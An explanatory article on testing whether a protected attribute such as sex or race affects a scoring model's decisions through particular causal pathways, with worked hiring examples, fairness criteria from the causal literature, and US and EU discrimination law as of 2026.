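# Testing whether a protected attribute affects a model's decisions through particular causal pathways

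## Protected attributes, causal graphs and why a gap in outcomes is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. The statistical models that employers, banks and insurers use to score people may give one group lower scores than another. To find out whether the attribute is responsible, and how it affects the decision, researchers use causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. A causal pathway is a chain of influences from the attribute to the decision, and a pathway test examines only some of these chains. For instance, an employer might want to know whether a model gives women lower scores because of their first names, while accepting differences in scores that are due to experience.

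Suppose a model that scores job applicants gives women 12 points less than men on average. This gap could have several causes. The model may deduct points when the application lists the applicant's sex as female, or when the applicant has a woman's first name. The women in this pool may have fewer years of experience, and the model may give higher scores for experience. Or the employer may recruit in two regions, with most of the women applying from the south, and the model may give higher scores to northerners of either sex. All four may be true at once. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a court would very likely judge the employer differently depending on the cause.

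### Graphs and equations

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Here sex has arrows to the score, first name and experience, and first name and experience each have an arrow to the score. Region has arrows to the score and to sex. The arrow from region to sex reflects the make-up of the applicant pool, where an applicant from the south is more likely to be a woman. It doesn't mean that moving south changes a person's sex.

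Experience is a mediator, a variable on a pathway between the attribute and the decision. An applicant's choice of department is also a mediator in the Berkeley admissions data. Region is a confounder, a common cause that makes sex and score correlated without either causing the other. A proxy is any variable that carries information about the attribute, regardless of its position in the graph. First name is both a proxy and a mediator, and region is both a proxy and a confounder. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, give another example of a proxy that the attribute does not cause: the religion of an applicant's parents, which is a good predictor of the applicant's own.

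A structural causal model adds numbers to the arrows. In the standard definition, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, follow, it has background variables that nothing else in the model causes, observed variables, and one equation for each observed variable. The equation fixes the variable's value from its direct causes and from the background, which acts as a noise term. For the job applicants, two of the equations might be:

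- experience = 8 − 2 × woman + noise
- score = 50 + 2 × experience + 6 × north − 3 × female name − 2 × woman

"Woman", "north" and "female name" are 1 where they apply and 0 otherwise. The noise averages zero and represents everything else that lengthens or shortens a career. Suppose that all the women and none of the men have female names, and that a quarter of the women and three quarters of the men come from the north. Men then average 70.5 points and women 58.5. Of this 12-point gap, 2 points come from the entry for sex, 3 from the name, 4 from experience and 3 from region.

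The two averages are not enough to recover this breakdown. If the model used only region, with the equation score = 50 + 24 × north, the gap would again be 12 points, but changing an applicant's sex would not change the score. A gap of zero would not show that sex has no effect, either. If the women had four more years of experience than the men instead of two fewer, the averages under the original scoring equation would be equal, although the model would still subtract 5 points from every woman's score for her name and her sex.

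### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Comparing the women in the pool with the men is an observation. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. In the example, setting sex to "woman" for all applicants and then to "man" for all applicants changes names, experience and the entry for sex, but not region. The difference in average scores is now 9 points. The other 3 points of the observed gap came from region, so they reflect the make-up of the pool rather than an effect of sex.

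Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe the general problem. When inputs share a common cause, learning the value of one changes what we should expect of the others, so comparing average outputs across the values of one input mixes its influence with theirs. Their smallest example is a function of two inputs that returns the first and does not use the second. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The average output is 1 among cases where the second input is 1, but it is one half if we set the second input to 1 in every case and leave the first unchanged. If the first input were a coded first name and the second the entry for sex, this would be a hiring model whose scores correlate perfectly with sex even though it does not use the entry.

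A counterfactual concerns a single person, such as the score a particular woman would have received had she been a man. Kusner and colleagues set out the usual calculation in three steps. Suppose a woman from the north has 7 years of experience and a score of 65. The first step is to infer her background variables from what is known about her. Women in the pool average 6 years of experience, so her noise term is +1. The second step is to set sex to "man", and the third is to run the equations again with her own noise term. As a man, she would have had 9 years of experience and a male name, and would have scored 74.

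The arithmetic is easy because the equations are given. For real applicants, someone has to propose the equations, and Kusner and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Nobody can check the answer of 74 directly, because no data set records the same person both as a woman and as a man.

### Deleting the attribute

Removing sex from the file, an obvious response to the gap, may close little or none of it. This approach is known as fairness through unawareness, which Kusner and colleagues define as the rule that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. In the example, deleting the sex term from the scoring equation closes 2 of the 12 points, but retraining the model without the sex entry may close none. Because names and sex coincide in this pool, the new model can deduct 5 points for a female name, where the old one deducted 3 for the name and 2 for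 the entry, and every applicant gets the same score as before.

A model may still be able to infer a protected attribute after names are removed as well. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of features can reveal an attribute when no single feature does, and browsing history is a standard example. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains why. A single feature may differ too little between groups to be useful for guessing, but small differences add up. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve, differs between women and men by a fifth of a standard deviation, and is independent of the others. With equal numbers of women and men, one feature is enough to guess a person's sex correctly 54% of the time, a hundred features 84% of the time, and four hundred about 98%. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), even an address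 may be enough to reintroduce an attribute. If the attribute helps predict the model's target, training will tend to make the model reconstruct it from such features.

Recent experiments with language models, which some employers now use to screen applications, show how much a résumé can reveal about gender even without a name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. The language models they tested identified gender with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980, on a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, they revealed these items one group at a time. With languages alone, the model scored 0.474, about what guessing would give. Adding activities raised the score to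 0.774, adding volunteering raised it to 0.861, and adding hobbies raised it to 0.980.

A model that can recover an attribute may not act on it, so Tan and colleagues also had 18 models judge the résumés. When the models scored them one at a time, the variants with male markers ranked above those with female markers in all four ethnic groups. When the models compared each variant with the unmarked original, the order held for Chinese and Caucasian applicants but reversed for Malay and Indian ones. The markers were deliberate stereotypes, such as building computers for men and baking for women, and Tan and colleagues do not present the results as rates of discrimination in actual hiring. Membership of a robotics club is a sign of sex, but it may also be a sign of skill, so some of the difference in scores may come from a difference in qualifications. Tan and colleagues doubt that this explains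 much, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

Deleting a protected attribute also may not remove its influence if the deletion comes after the attribute has shaped other parts of the text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names and had several language models write the résumés. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still reliably tell which résumés had been written for women, though it was much worse at telling Turkish names from German ones. Since the profiles were identical, the signal could only have come from the names. The names had influenced the wording, which is a mediator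 that remains after they are removed. The study did not run a hiring decision on these texts, so whether a screening model would respond to the traces is open. The paper does cite one case of a model responding to such traces, a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned, which had learned from past hiring to penalise terms and experiences more common among women.

Deleting the protected attribute can even create an effect that was absent before. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer leaves out race and predicts from the colour of the car, it overcharges members of that race. With race in the data, a linear model can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race, leaving the part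 that tracks aggressive driving.

### The applicant's history and the model's computation

So far the example has treated two causal graphs as one. The first, the social graph, describes how society produces an applicant's file, including how sex influences names and years of experience and how region shapes the pool. The second describes how the model turns that file into a score. The experience equation above belongs to the social graph, and the scoring equation belongs to the model's computation.

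Changing the religion recorded in a model's data can have different effects from changing a person's actual religion, as an example from Chockler and Halpern shows. A bank's system learns from social media which religious holidays a loan applicant celebrates. The holidays depend on the applicant's religion, but in the bank's network they are a separate input with no arrow from religion, and the designers may not know that the network uses them. Changing the entry for religion in the bank's data therefore leaves the holidays unchanged. Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for a person's true features and the values that go into the algorithm for this reason, and *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) makes the same separation for data points. *Fair Enough?* (2023) applies the distinction to job applications. Changing the origin declared on a CV changes how a reader perceives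 the applicant, but it doesn't change the other things, such as education, that would have been different if the applicant's true origin were different.

In the example, changing the entry for sex in a woman's file raises her score by 2 points. Changing both the entry and her name raises it by 5. If she had been a man all along, her score would have been 9 points higher. These figures are consistent because each measures the effect of a different change.

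A test may concern either graph or both. A labour economist could study whether sex affects years of experience without seeing the model, because that question is about society. Whether a different first name changes the score is a question about the model, and running the model on altered files is enough to answer it. Janzing and colleagues stress that this takes no knowledge of how the true features influence one another. Testing whether sex lowers scores through experience involves both graphs. In the example, two fewer years of experience, at 2 points a year, lower the score by 4 points.

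The result of a test can also depend on where the tester takes the model to begin. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that may use salaries and convert them into an internal currency. When it converts them, it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The network can then base every decision on sex while appearing to use only salary. Chockler and Halpern therefore propose that the bank disclose which data it collects, where the data come from and how it computes each input, and that it let the regulator run the system on inputs she chooses. The rest of the network could remain secret.

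To assess a pathway test, we need to know what it tests, what a pass would mean, and what the tester must know to run it. Swapping first names on application files tests one pathway through the model. A pass means that the names tried made no difference to the model's output on the files tried, but the test does not examine pathways through experience or hobbies. The tester needs little more than files and access to the model. Asking whether an applicant would have scored the same had she been a man tests every pathway. A pass would mean far more, but the tester would need equations for how her life would have differed, as well as equations for the model.

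## Criteria that ask about one pathway at a time

Some criteria change the protected attribute along certain causal pathways and leave the others unchanged. They fall between swapping an applicant's name and imagining her as a man. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, examine nineteen causal criteria of fairness, most of which are built from a few definitions.

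One small scoring model can illustrate these definitions. A is 1 for women and 0 for men, Q measures qualification, N measures how strongly the first name signals a woman, and S is the score:

- Q = 1 + 0.5A + noise
- N = A + noise
- S = 10 + 4Q − 3N + A

The noise terms average zero and are independent of each other and of A. Being a woman raises Q by 0.5 on average, which adds 2 points. It also raises N by 1, which subtracts 3 points, and the scoring equation adds 1 point directly for the entry "woman". These effects sum to zero, so women and men both average 14 points.

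### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write S(1) for the score an applicant would get if an intervention set A to 1, S(0) for the score if it set A to 0, and E for the average over all applicants. The total effect compares the two averages:

total effect = E[S(1)] − E[S(0)] = 14 − 14 = 0

The total effect is zero even though all three pathways are active. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, dating from 2001) gives a medical example of opposing pathways. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how many users would otherwise become pregnant, while its direct biological effect stays the same.

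Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) point out in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that exact cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors. For example, a company that adjusts its scoring model until women and men have the same average score could easily end up with the equation above.

To isolate the direct pathway, we have to combine inputs that belong to different versions of the applicant. Let S(1, Q(0), N(0)) be the score when the scoring equation receives A = 1, but Q and N keep the values they would have had under A = 0. The natural direct effect is then

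E[S(1, Q(0), N(0))] − E[S(0)] = 15 − 14 = +1

This is the average change in men's scores if the model read "woman" in their files and nothing else changed. Pearl took the idea from a 1996 American court ruling on employment discrimination, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way toward an employee of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". The natural indirect effect does the reverse. It leaves the entry alone and gives men the qualifications and names they would have had as women:

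E[S(0, Q(1), N(1))] − E[S(0)] = 13 − 14 = −1

"Natural" means that each person's mediators keep the values they would have had anyway. A controlled effect instead fixes the mediators at the same level for everyone. Pearl describes a drug that works only alongside aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is given the drug. Without the drug he takes no aspirin, so the drug's natural direct effect on him is zero. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero, because the drug would work if a doctor also gave him aspirin.

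Mixed quantities such as S(1, Q(0), N(0)) can seem artificial because nobody is a woman in one respect and a man in another. To interpret them, Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, suggest thinking of a cause with separable parts. Smoking, for example, consists of nicotine and smoke, and a nicotine patch delivers the nicotine without the smoke. An application file is separable in the same way, because a tester can change the entry for sex without changing the name.

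The direct effect also depends on which mediators the analyst lists. If the analyst leaves N out of the graph, its −3 becomes part of the direct effect, which changes from +1 to −2.

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that this holds for linear models but not in general. In every model, the total effect equals the direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 minus the indirect effect of changing it back from 1 to 0. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect as the negative of that reverse effect, E[S(1)] − E[S(1, Q(0), N(0))], so their direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. If the scoring equation had an extra term AQ, their indirect effect would be half a point higher than Pearl's, because they let qualifications change while A is held at 1.

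### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned the imagined change of group into a requirement on every applicant. Let X be everything in the applicant's record apart from the attribute. A score is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every group a, every alternative group a′ and every possible score s,

P(S(a) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | X = x, A = a)

For applicants in group a with record x, the distribution of scores must be the same as it would have been if they had always belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues describe this as an individual-level definition, but strictly it concerns everyone who shares a record, and those people may differ in unrecorded ways.

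In the example, the record contains Q and N, which are enough to work out an applicant's noise terms. A woman with Q = 2 and N = 1.5 scores 10 + 8 − 4.5 + 1 = 14.5. As a man, she would have had Q = 1.5 and N = 0.5, and would have scored 10 + 6 − 1.5 = 14.5. Every applicant's two scores match in this way, so the model is counterfactually fair, even though each woman loses 3 points through her name. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. A model may use other variables only if the attribute's overall influence disappears, which they do not expect to happen in general.

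Counterfactual fairness also rejects some models that many employers would defend. If the score were 10 + 4Q and didn't use name or sex, women would average 2 points more than men because of their qualifications, and the model would fail. The criterion can't distinguish this case from one in which the 2 points come from the name.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues find it tedious in practice to judge every pathway separately, so they have the analyst label variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Their example is the choice of department by applicants to the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A score shows unresolved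 discrimination if some causal pathway from the attribute to the score passes through no resolving variable.

If Q is resolving, the example has unresolved discrimination along two pathways, the direct one and the one through the name. Because the criterion depends only on the graph, opposing pathways can't cancel, but the result doesn't measure how much a pathway matters.

Their other label is "proxy", in a narrower sense than the one used so far: a variable that the attribute affects and that, in the analyst's view, should not influence the score. The region in the earlier hiring example would not qualify, because an applicant's sex does not affect it. A model is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to any value for everyone leaves the distribution of scores unchanged:

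P(S | do(N = n)) = P(S | do(N = n′)) for all n and n′

Here "do" marks an intervention. The example fails the criterion because each unit of N subtracts 3 points. The criterion measures the influence of the name, which can differ from the influence of sex through the name. If being a woman raised N by only 0.1, the effect of sex along this pathway would shrink to −0.3, but each unit of N would still subtract 3 points.

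Ignoring a proxy may not be enough to pass. Kilbertus and colleagues give an example in which the proxy P influences another input, X = αA + βP + noise, and the model computes λ₁P + λ₂X. Once P is set to p, the score contains the term (λ₁ + λ₂β)p. A model that leaves P out has λ₁ = 0 and fails if it uses X and β is not zero. To pass, the model needs λ₁ = −λ₂β, so that the proxy's direct effect on the score cancels its effect through X.

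The two criteria differ in how they handle variables without a label. Suppose sex also affected an applicant's hobbies, the model used them, and the analyst had labelled them neither resolving nor a proxy. The pathway through hobbies would count as unresolved discrimination but not as proxy discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues call the first viewpoint sceptical and the second benevolent. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that, under both criteria, the pathways through a labelled variable are either all acceptable or all discriminatory.

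### Effects along chosen pathways

A path-specific effect gives the size of the influence along any set of pathways. Pearl defines it by changing what each equation receives. Along the arrows of the chosen pathways, an equation receives the values that follow from the new attribute. Along all other arrows it receives the values from before the change. For the pathway through the name, the effect is

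E[S(0, Q(0), N(1))] − E[S(0)] = 11 − 14 = −3

The procedure is less obvious when mediators affect one another. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, work through an example from college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, and opportunities affect both an applicant's preparation and her test score. Preparation also affects the test score, and the college decides on the basis of race and test score. To find the effect of race along the chain from opportunities to test score to decision, the analyst would:

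1. compute opportunities twice, once for the applicant's actual race and once for the other race;
2. compute preparation from the actual opportunities, because the chain does not include preparation;
3. compute the test score from the changed opportunities and the actual preparation;
4. compute the decision from that test score and the applicant's actual race.

Opportunities thus take two values at once, one for the test score and one for preparation. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) gives general formulas of this kind for two mediators when one affects the other.

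Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along pathways the analyst has forbidden, and they require its average to lie between a lower and an upper bound. Setting both bounds to zero allows no average effect. If the name is the only forbidden pathway and the bounds are −0.5 and +0.5, the example fails because its average effect along that pathway is −3. They also propose a repair, which *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) restates as fitting the data as closely as possible while keeping the effect within the bounds.

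A bound on the joint effect of several pathways again allows their effects to cancel. If the analyst forbids both the name and the direct pathway, their joint effect is −3 + 1 = −2. If the entry "woman" were worth 3 points instead of 1, the joint effect would be zero, and the model would pass even though both forbidden pathways were active. To rule this out, the analyst has to bound each pathway separately.

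*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if she would have received the same decision had her attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. The woman with Q = 2 and N = 1.5 keeps her qualifications and the entry for sex, but her N becomes 0.5, the value it would have had if she were a man. Her score rises from 14.5 to 17.5, so the model unfairly lowers her score by 3 points, although it passed the test of counterfactual fairness.

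Chiappa and Gillam also consider an unfair influence that reaches the decision through an otherwise acceptable variable. In their linear model, the attribute affects a mediator M unfairly and also has a direct, fair effect on a variable L. M affects both L and the decision, and L affects the decision. Let a be the direct effect of the attribute on the decision, which they also count as unfair, b its effect on M, c the effect of M on the decision, d the effect of M on L, and e the effect of L on the decision. The unfair effect is a + b(c + de). To correct a person's data, they remove the attribute's influence from M and recompute L from the corrected M, keeping the attribute's direct influence on L.

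### Averages, groups and individuals

Most of these definitions fit a general form that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, propose. It requires two choices: a set of pathways π and a set of recorded facts o about the people concerned. The effect on the chance of a score s is

P(S(1 along π, 0 elsewhere) = s | o) − P(S(0) = s | o)

A model satisfies the criterion if this difference is zero or, in a looser version, if its absolute value is at most a tolerance τ. The comparison covers the whole population if o contains no facts, and only people with the same record as the applicant if o contains the applicant's full record.

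| Criterion | What changes | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | the attribute, along all pathways | everyone, on average |
| Natural direct effect (Pearl) | the attribute, along the direct pathway | everyone, on average |
| Natural indirect effect (Pearl) | the attribute, along all pathways through mediators | everyone, on average |
| Counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | the attribute, along all pathways | people with the same record |
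| No unresolved discrimination (Kilbertus and colleagues) | nothing; the graph decides | nobody |
| No proxy discrimination (Kilbertus and colleagues) | the proxy | everyone, by distribution of scores |
| Bounded path-specific effect (Nabi and Shpitser) | the attribute, along forbidden pathways | everyone, on average |
| Path-specific counterfactual fairness (Chiappa and Gillam) | the attribute, along unfair pathways | one person |
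| General form (Wu and colleagues) | the attribute, along any chosen set | any group the recorded facts pick out |

Kilbertus and colleagues also offer two variants of proxy discrimination, one that compares only average scores and one that compares cases with the same features. They note that the second still does not compare a person with herself. Wu and colleagues used their form to find a gap in the literature, as they knew of no study of discrimination against an individual along indirect pathways. Conditioning on more facts about a person brings the comparison closer to that one person, but often makes it harder to compute from data.

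An average can conceal opposite effects on different people. Makhlouf and colleagues invented 24 job applicants and specified both the decision each one received and the decision each would have received as the other sex. The employer hires 5 of the 12 women and 5 of the 12 men. If all 24 were women, 12 would be hired, and if all were men, 9 would be, so the total effect of being a woman is +1/8. Sex changes the decision for five people, including one woman who was rejected but would have been hired as a man.

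The direct effect can also average to zero when the attribute affects individual decisions. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe a start-up where younger women are 20 percentage points less likely to get a job than younger men, and older men are 20 points less likely than older women. Half the applicants are young, so the two effects cancel and the average direct effect is zero, although the employer uses sex in every decision.

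### When pathways interact

In the example so far, each pathway contributes the same amount whatever the others do, because the scoring equation only adds. Now add the term 2QN, so that qualification earns more when the name signals a woman. With the entry for sex held at 0, the average scores are:

| | N at its A = 0 level | N at its A = 1 level |
|---|---|---|
| Q at its A = 0 level | 14 | 13 |
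| Q at its A = 1 level | 16 | 16 |

The entry "woman" still adds 1 point, so women now average 17 and men 14, and the total effect is 3. The effects through Q and N each depend on the level of the other. With the other pathways held at their A = 0 levels, the effects are +2 through Q, −1 through N and +1 through the entry, which sum to 2. With the others held at their A = 1 levels, the effects are +3, 0 and +1, which sum to 4.

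To get shares that sum to 3, the analyst can change the pathways one after another. Changing Q first gives +2 for Q and 0 for N, while changing N first gives −1 for N and +3 for Q. One point arises only when both have changed, and it goes to the pathway changed second. Nothing in the model or the data favours either order. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) makes the effects add up by pairing a "pure" effect along some pathways with a "total" effect along the rest.

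The choice of reference group can decide whether a model passes. A path-specific effect is the effect of changing the attribute along one pathway while the other pathways keep the reference group's values. With men as the reference group, the pathway through the name has an effect of −1, so the model fails a criterion that requires no effect, but with women as the reference group the effect is zero and the same model passes. A report on a pathway effect should therefore name the reference group.

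Analysts can avoid choosing an order by averaging each pathway's share over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. The shares are then +2.5 for Q, −0.5 for N and +1 for the direct pathway, which sum to 3. Averaging splits the disputed point equally between Q and N, but equal division is itself a convention, and +2.5 is not the effect of changing Q at either level of N. Averaging can also create a new cancellation if, for example, the added term is 2.4QN. The effect through N is then −0.6 in one order and +0.6 in the other, so its average share is zero. The number of orders grows quickly with the number of pathways, and exceeds 3.6 million for ten.

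Interaction also makes the effect differ between people. With the term 2QN, the total effect for one applicant is 3 plus twice her noise in Q plus her noise in N. If the noise is negative enough for some women, they score lower than they would have as men, even though the average effect is +3. The model is no longer counterfactually fair.

### The standard fairness model

Real datasets contain many more than two mediators, and few analysts could draw every arrow between them. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the standard fairness model, that sorts the variables into the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. They apply it to COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people on parole would re-offend. Race is the protected attribute, age and gender are the confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the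 degree of the charge are the mediators. The program was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white people as high risk than white people.

The template splits such a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, where "spurious" means the part due to confounders:

observed gap = direct effect (0 to 1) − indirect effect (1 to 0) + spurious part

The minus sign appears because Plečko and Bareinboim, like Pearl, use the indirect effect of the reverse change. For the spurious part, they take the average score that everyone would have if an intervention put them in a given group, and subtract the average score observed in that group. The spurious part is this difference for group 0 minus the difference for group 1.

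Suppose the scoring equation omits the term 2QN and the model adds 2 points for applicants from the north. As in the earlier hiring example, a quarter of the women and three quarters of the men are northerners. Women then average 14.5 points and men 15.5, so the observed gap is −1. It splits into a direct part of +1, an indirect part of −1 and a spurious part of −1.

Plečko and Bareinboim also compute these parts for one group at a time, using measures they credit to a 2018 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim. In the start-up example, most of the women are young, so the direct effect for women alone is not zero. The analyst would therefore detect the discrimination that did not show up in the overall average.

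Grouping the variables saves the analyst a good deal of work, because the analyst only has to assign each variable to a group and judge whether unrecorded common causes link the groups. The basic template assumes that none do. For COMPAS, the analyst does not have to decide whether juvenile offences affect the number of later offences or the degree of the charge.

However, a single figure for all mediators can hide the pathway of interest. In the example, the indirect part of −1 combines +2 through qualification with −3 through the name. An employer who accepts the first effect but forbids the second can't judge the model from their sum. If each unit of N subtracted 2 points instead of 3, the indirect part would be zero and would not reveal the penalty on women's names. Separating the two effects requires a graph of the mediators, which the template lets the analyst leave out.

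People can disagree about whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, but Kusner and colleagues describe a city where historical segregation makes a resident's neighbourhood depend on race, which would make neighbourhood a mediator. Region in the scoring example may be open to the same doubt. If region is a mediator, its −1 moves from the spurious part to the indirect part, and the total effect changes from 0 to −1, although the model and the data are the same.

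## Which pathways count as wrongful, and whether race or sex can be a cause

Any criterion that allows some causal pathways and forbids others needs a list of the allowed ones. Choosing that list takes judgement, because nobody can compute it from data. Counterfactual fairness doesn't need a list because it forbids every pathway, but that is also a judgement.

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim write the judgement about which pathways a decision may use as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each allowed pathway. Allowing none leads to statistical parity, where scores have the same distribution in every group. Allowing all of them leads to predictive parity, where people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome regardless of group. If the pathways are direct, indirect and spurious, there are six other combinations between these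 two.

Earlier path-specific criteria set no limit on the effect along an allowed pathway. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that this effect should equal the attribute's effect on the real outcome along the same pathway. In the first hiring example, women have two fewer years of experience and lose 4 points for it. Suppose the employer wants the score to predict a later performance rating, and two fewer years lower that rating by only 3 points. The model then deducts one point too many, even if everyone accepts experience as a criterion. This check depends on the ratings being sound. If managers underrate anyone with a short career, a model can reproduce their prejudice and still pass.

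Researchers disagree about who should decide which pathways are wrongful. Plečko and Bareinboim leave it to social consensus and the law. Chockler and Halpern give the decision to a regulator. A bank, for example, would build its system and then ask the regulator to allow particular inputs, such as salary. They expect some cases to be hard, such as a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because those graduates have done best in the past, when the preference puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. Groups who object to the regulator's choice might challenge it in court. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, suggest that experts in the field sort mediators into "explaining" variables, which justify a difference, and "proxy" variables, which don't. Such experts can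 tell an employer whether community service predicts good work, but they have no special authority on whether the employer may rely on it, which is partly a moral and legal question.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on employment discrimination, allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, a worker argues that an employer treated her worse because of her race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In a disparate-impact claim, she argues that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages her group more than others, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately disadvantaged black applicants and employees,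 and neither was significantly related to job performance.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, describes the three steps of a claim that reaches trial:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
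2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Most pathway criteria have no equivalent of the third step. They label a mediator as allowed or forbidden regardless of what else the employer could have used.

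Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct effect, disparate impact to indirect effects, and business necessity to the choice of allowed pathways. The match is useful but inexact, because disparate treatment can also work through an indirect effect. An employer who rejects applicants with female first names to avoid hiring women treats them worse because of their sex, even though sex affects the decision through a mediator, the name.

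Disparate impact can also arise when the attribute has no effect on the score, because the statutory test is whether the practice causes the disparity. In the first hiring example, region is a confounder, so the 3 points of the gap that come from it are not an effect of sex. A woman could still challenge the extra points for northerners. To represent her claim in Plečko and Bareinboim's scheme, the analyst would have to forbid the spurious part of the gap.

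A direct effect can be lawful, although Binkyte and colleagues hold that it can never be justified. Title VII lets employers use religion, sex or national origin in the narrow circumstances where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", but has no such exception for race.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law makes a similar distinction in its Race Equality Directive (2000) and its directive on equal treatment of women and men in employment (2006). Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of the attribute, and it is lawful only under narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The classification therefore affects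 whether an employer can justify a practice.

The legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination doesn't always match the distinction between direct and indirect effects in a causal graph. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since employers can refuse only women for that reason. In a causal graph, pregnancy would be a mediator between sex and the hiring decision, so the effect would be indirect. An analyst who treated every mediated effect as indirect discrimination would allow the employer a defence that the Court ruled out.

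The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't change these definitions. It classes systems for recruiting and evaluating job applicants as high-risk, and requires their providers to examine training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It doesn't specify which pathways to test. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these systems.

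### American enforcement in 2026

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability in employment, although the statute has not changed. In its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), dated 4 June, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, acknowledges the 1991 amendment but says it will eliminate disparate impact from its investigations "to the maximum degree possible" and will not start or continue lawsuits based on the theory.

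Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's existing guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, and the Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment. An employer who discards results in response to a pathway test could face the same claim.

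The Office of Legal Counsel also proposed a narrower reading of the statute, under which aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements would be presumed job-related. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers need only show that such a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Pathways through these mediators would be allowed by default, unless the mediator had no plausible connection to the job. Duke Power's requirements were similar, so the presumption could matter a great deal when a worker has little evidence about the job.

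The DOJ opinion is "not itself a change in the statute or regulations", as a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* put it. Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026), lawyers writing for employers, point out that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. So an employer can't safely assume a pathway is lawful just because the EEOC is no longer interested in challenging it.

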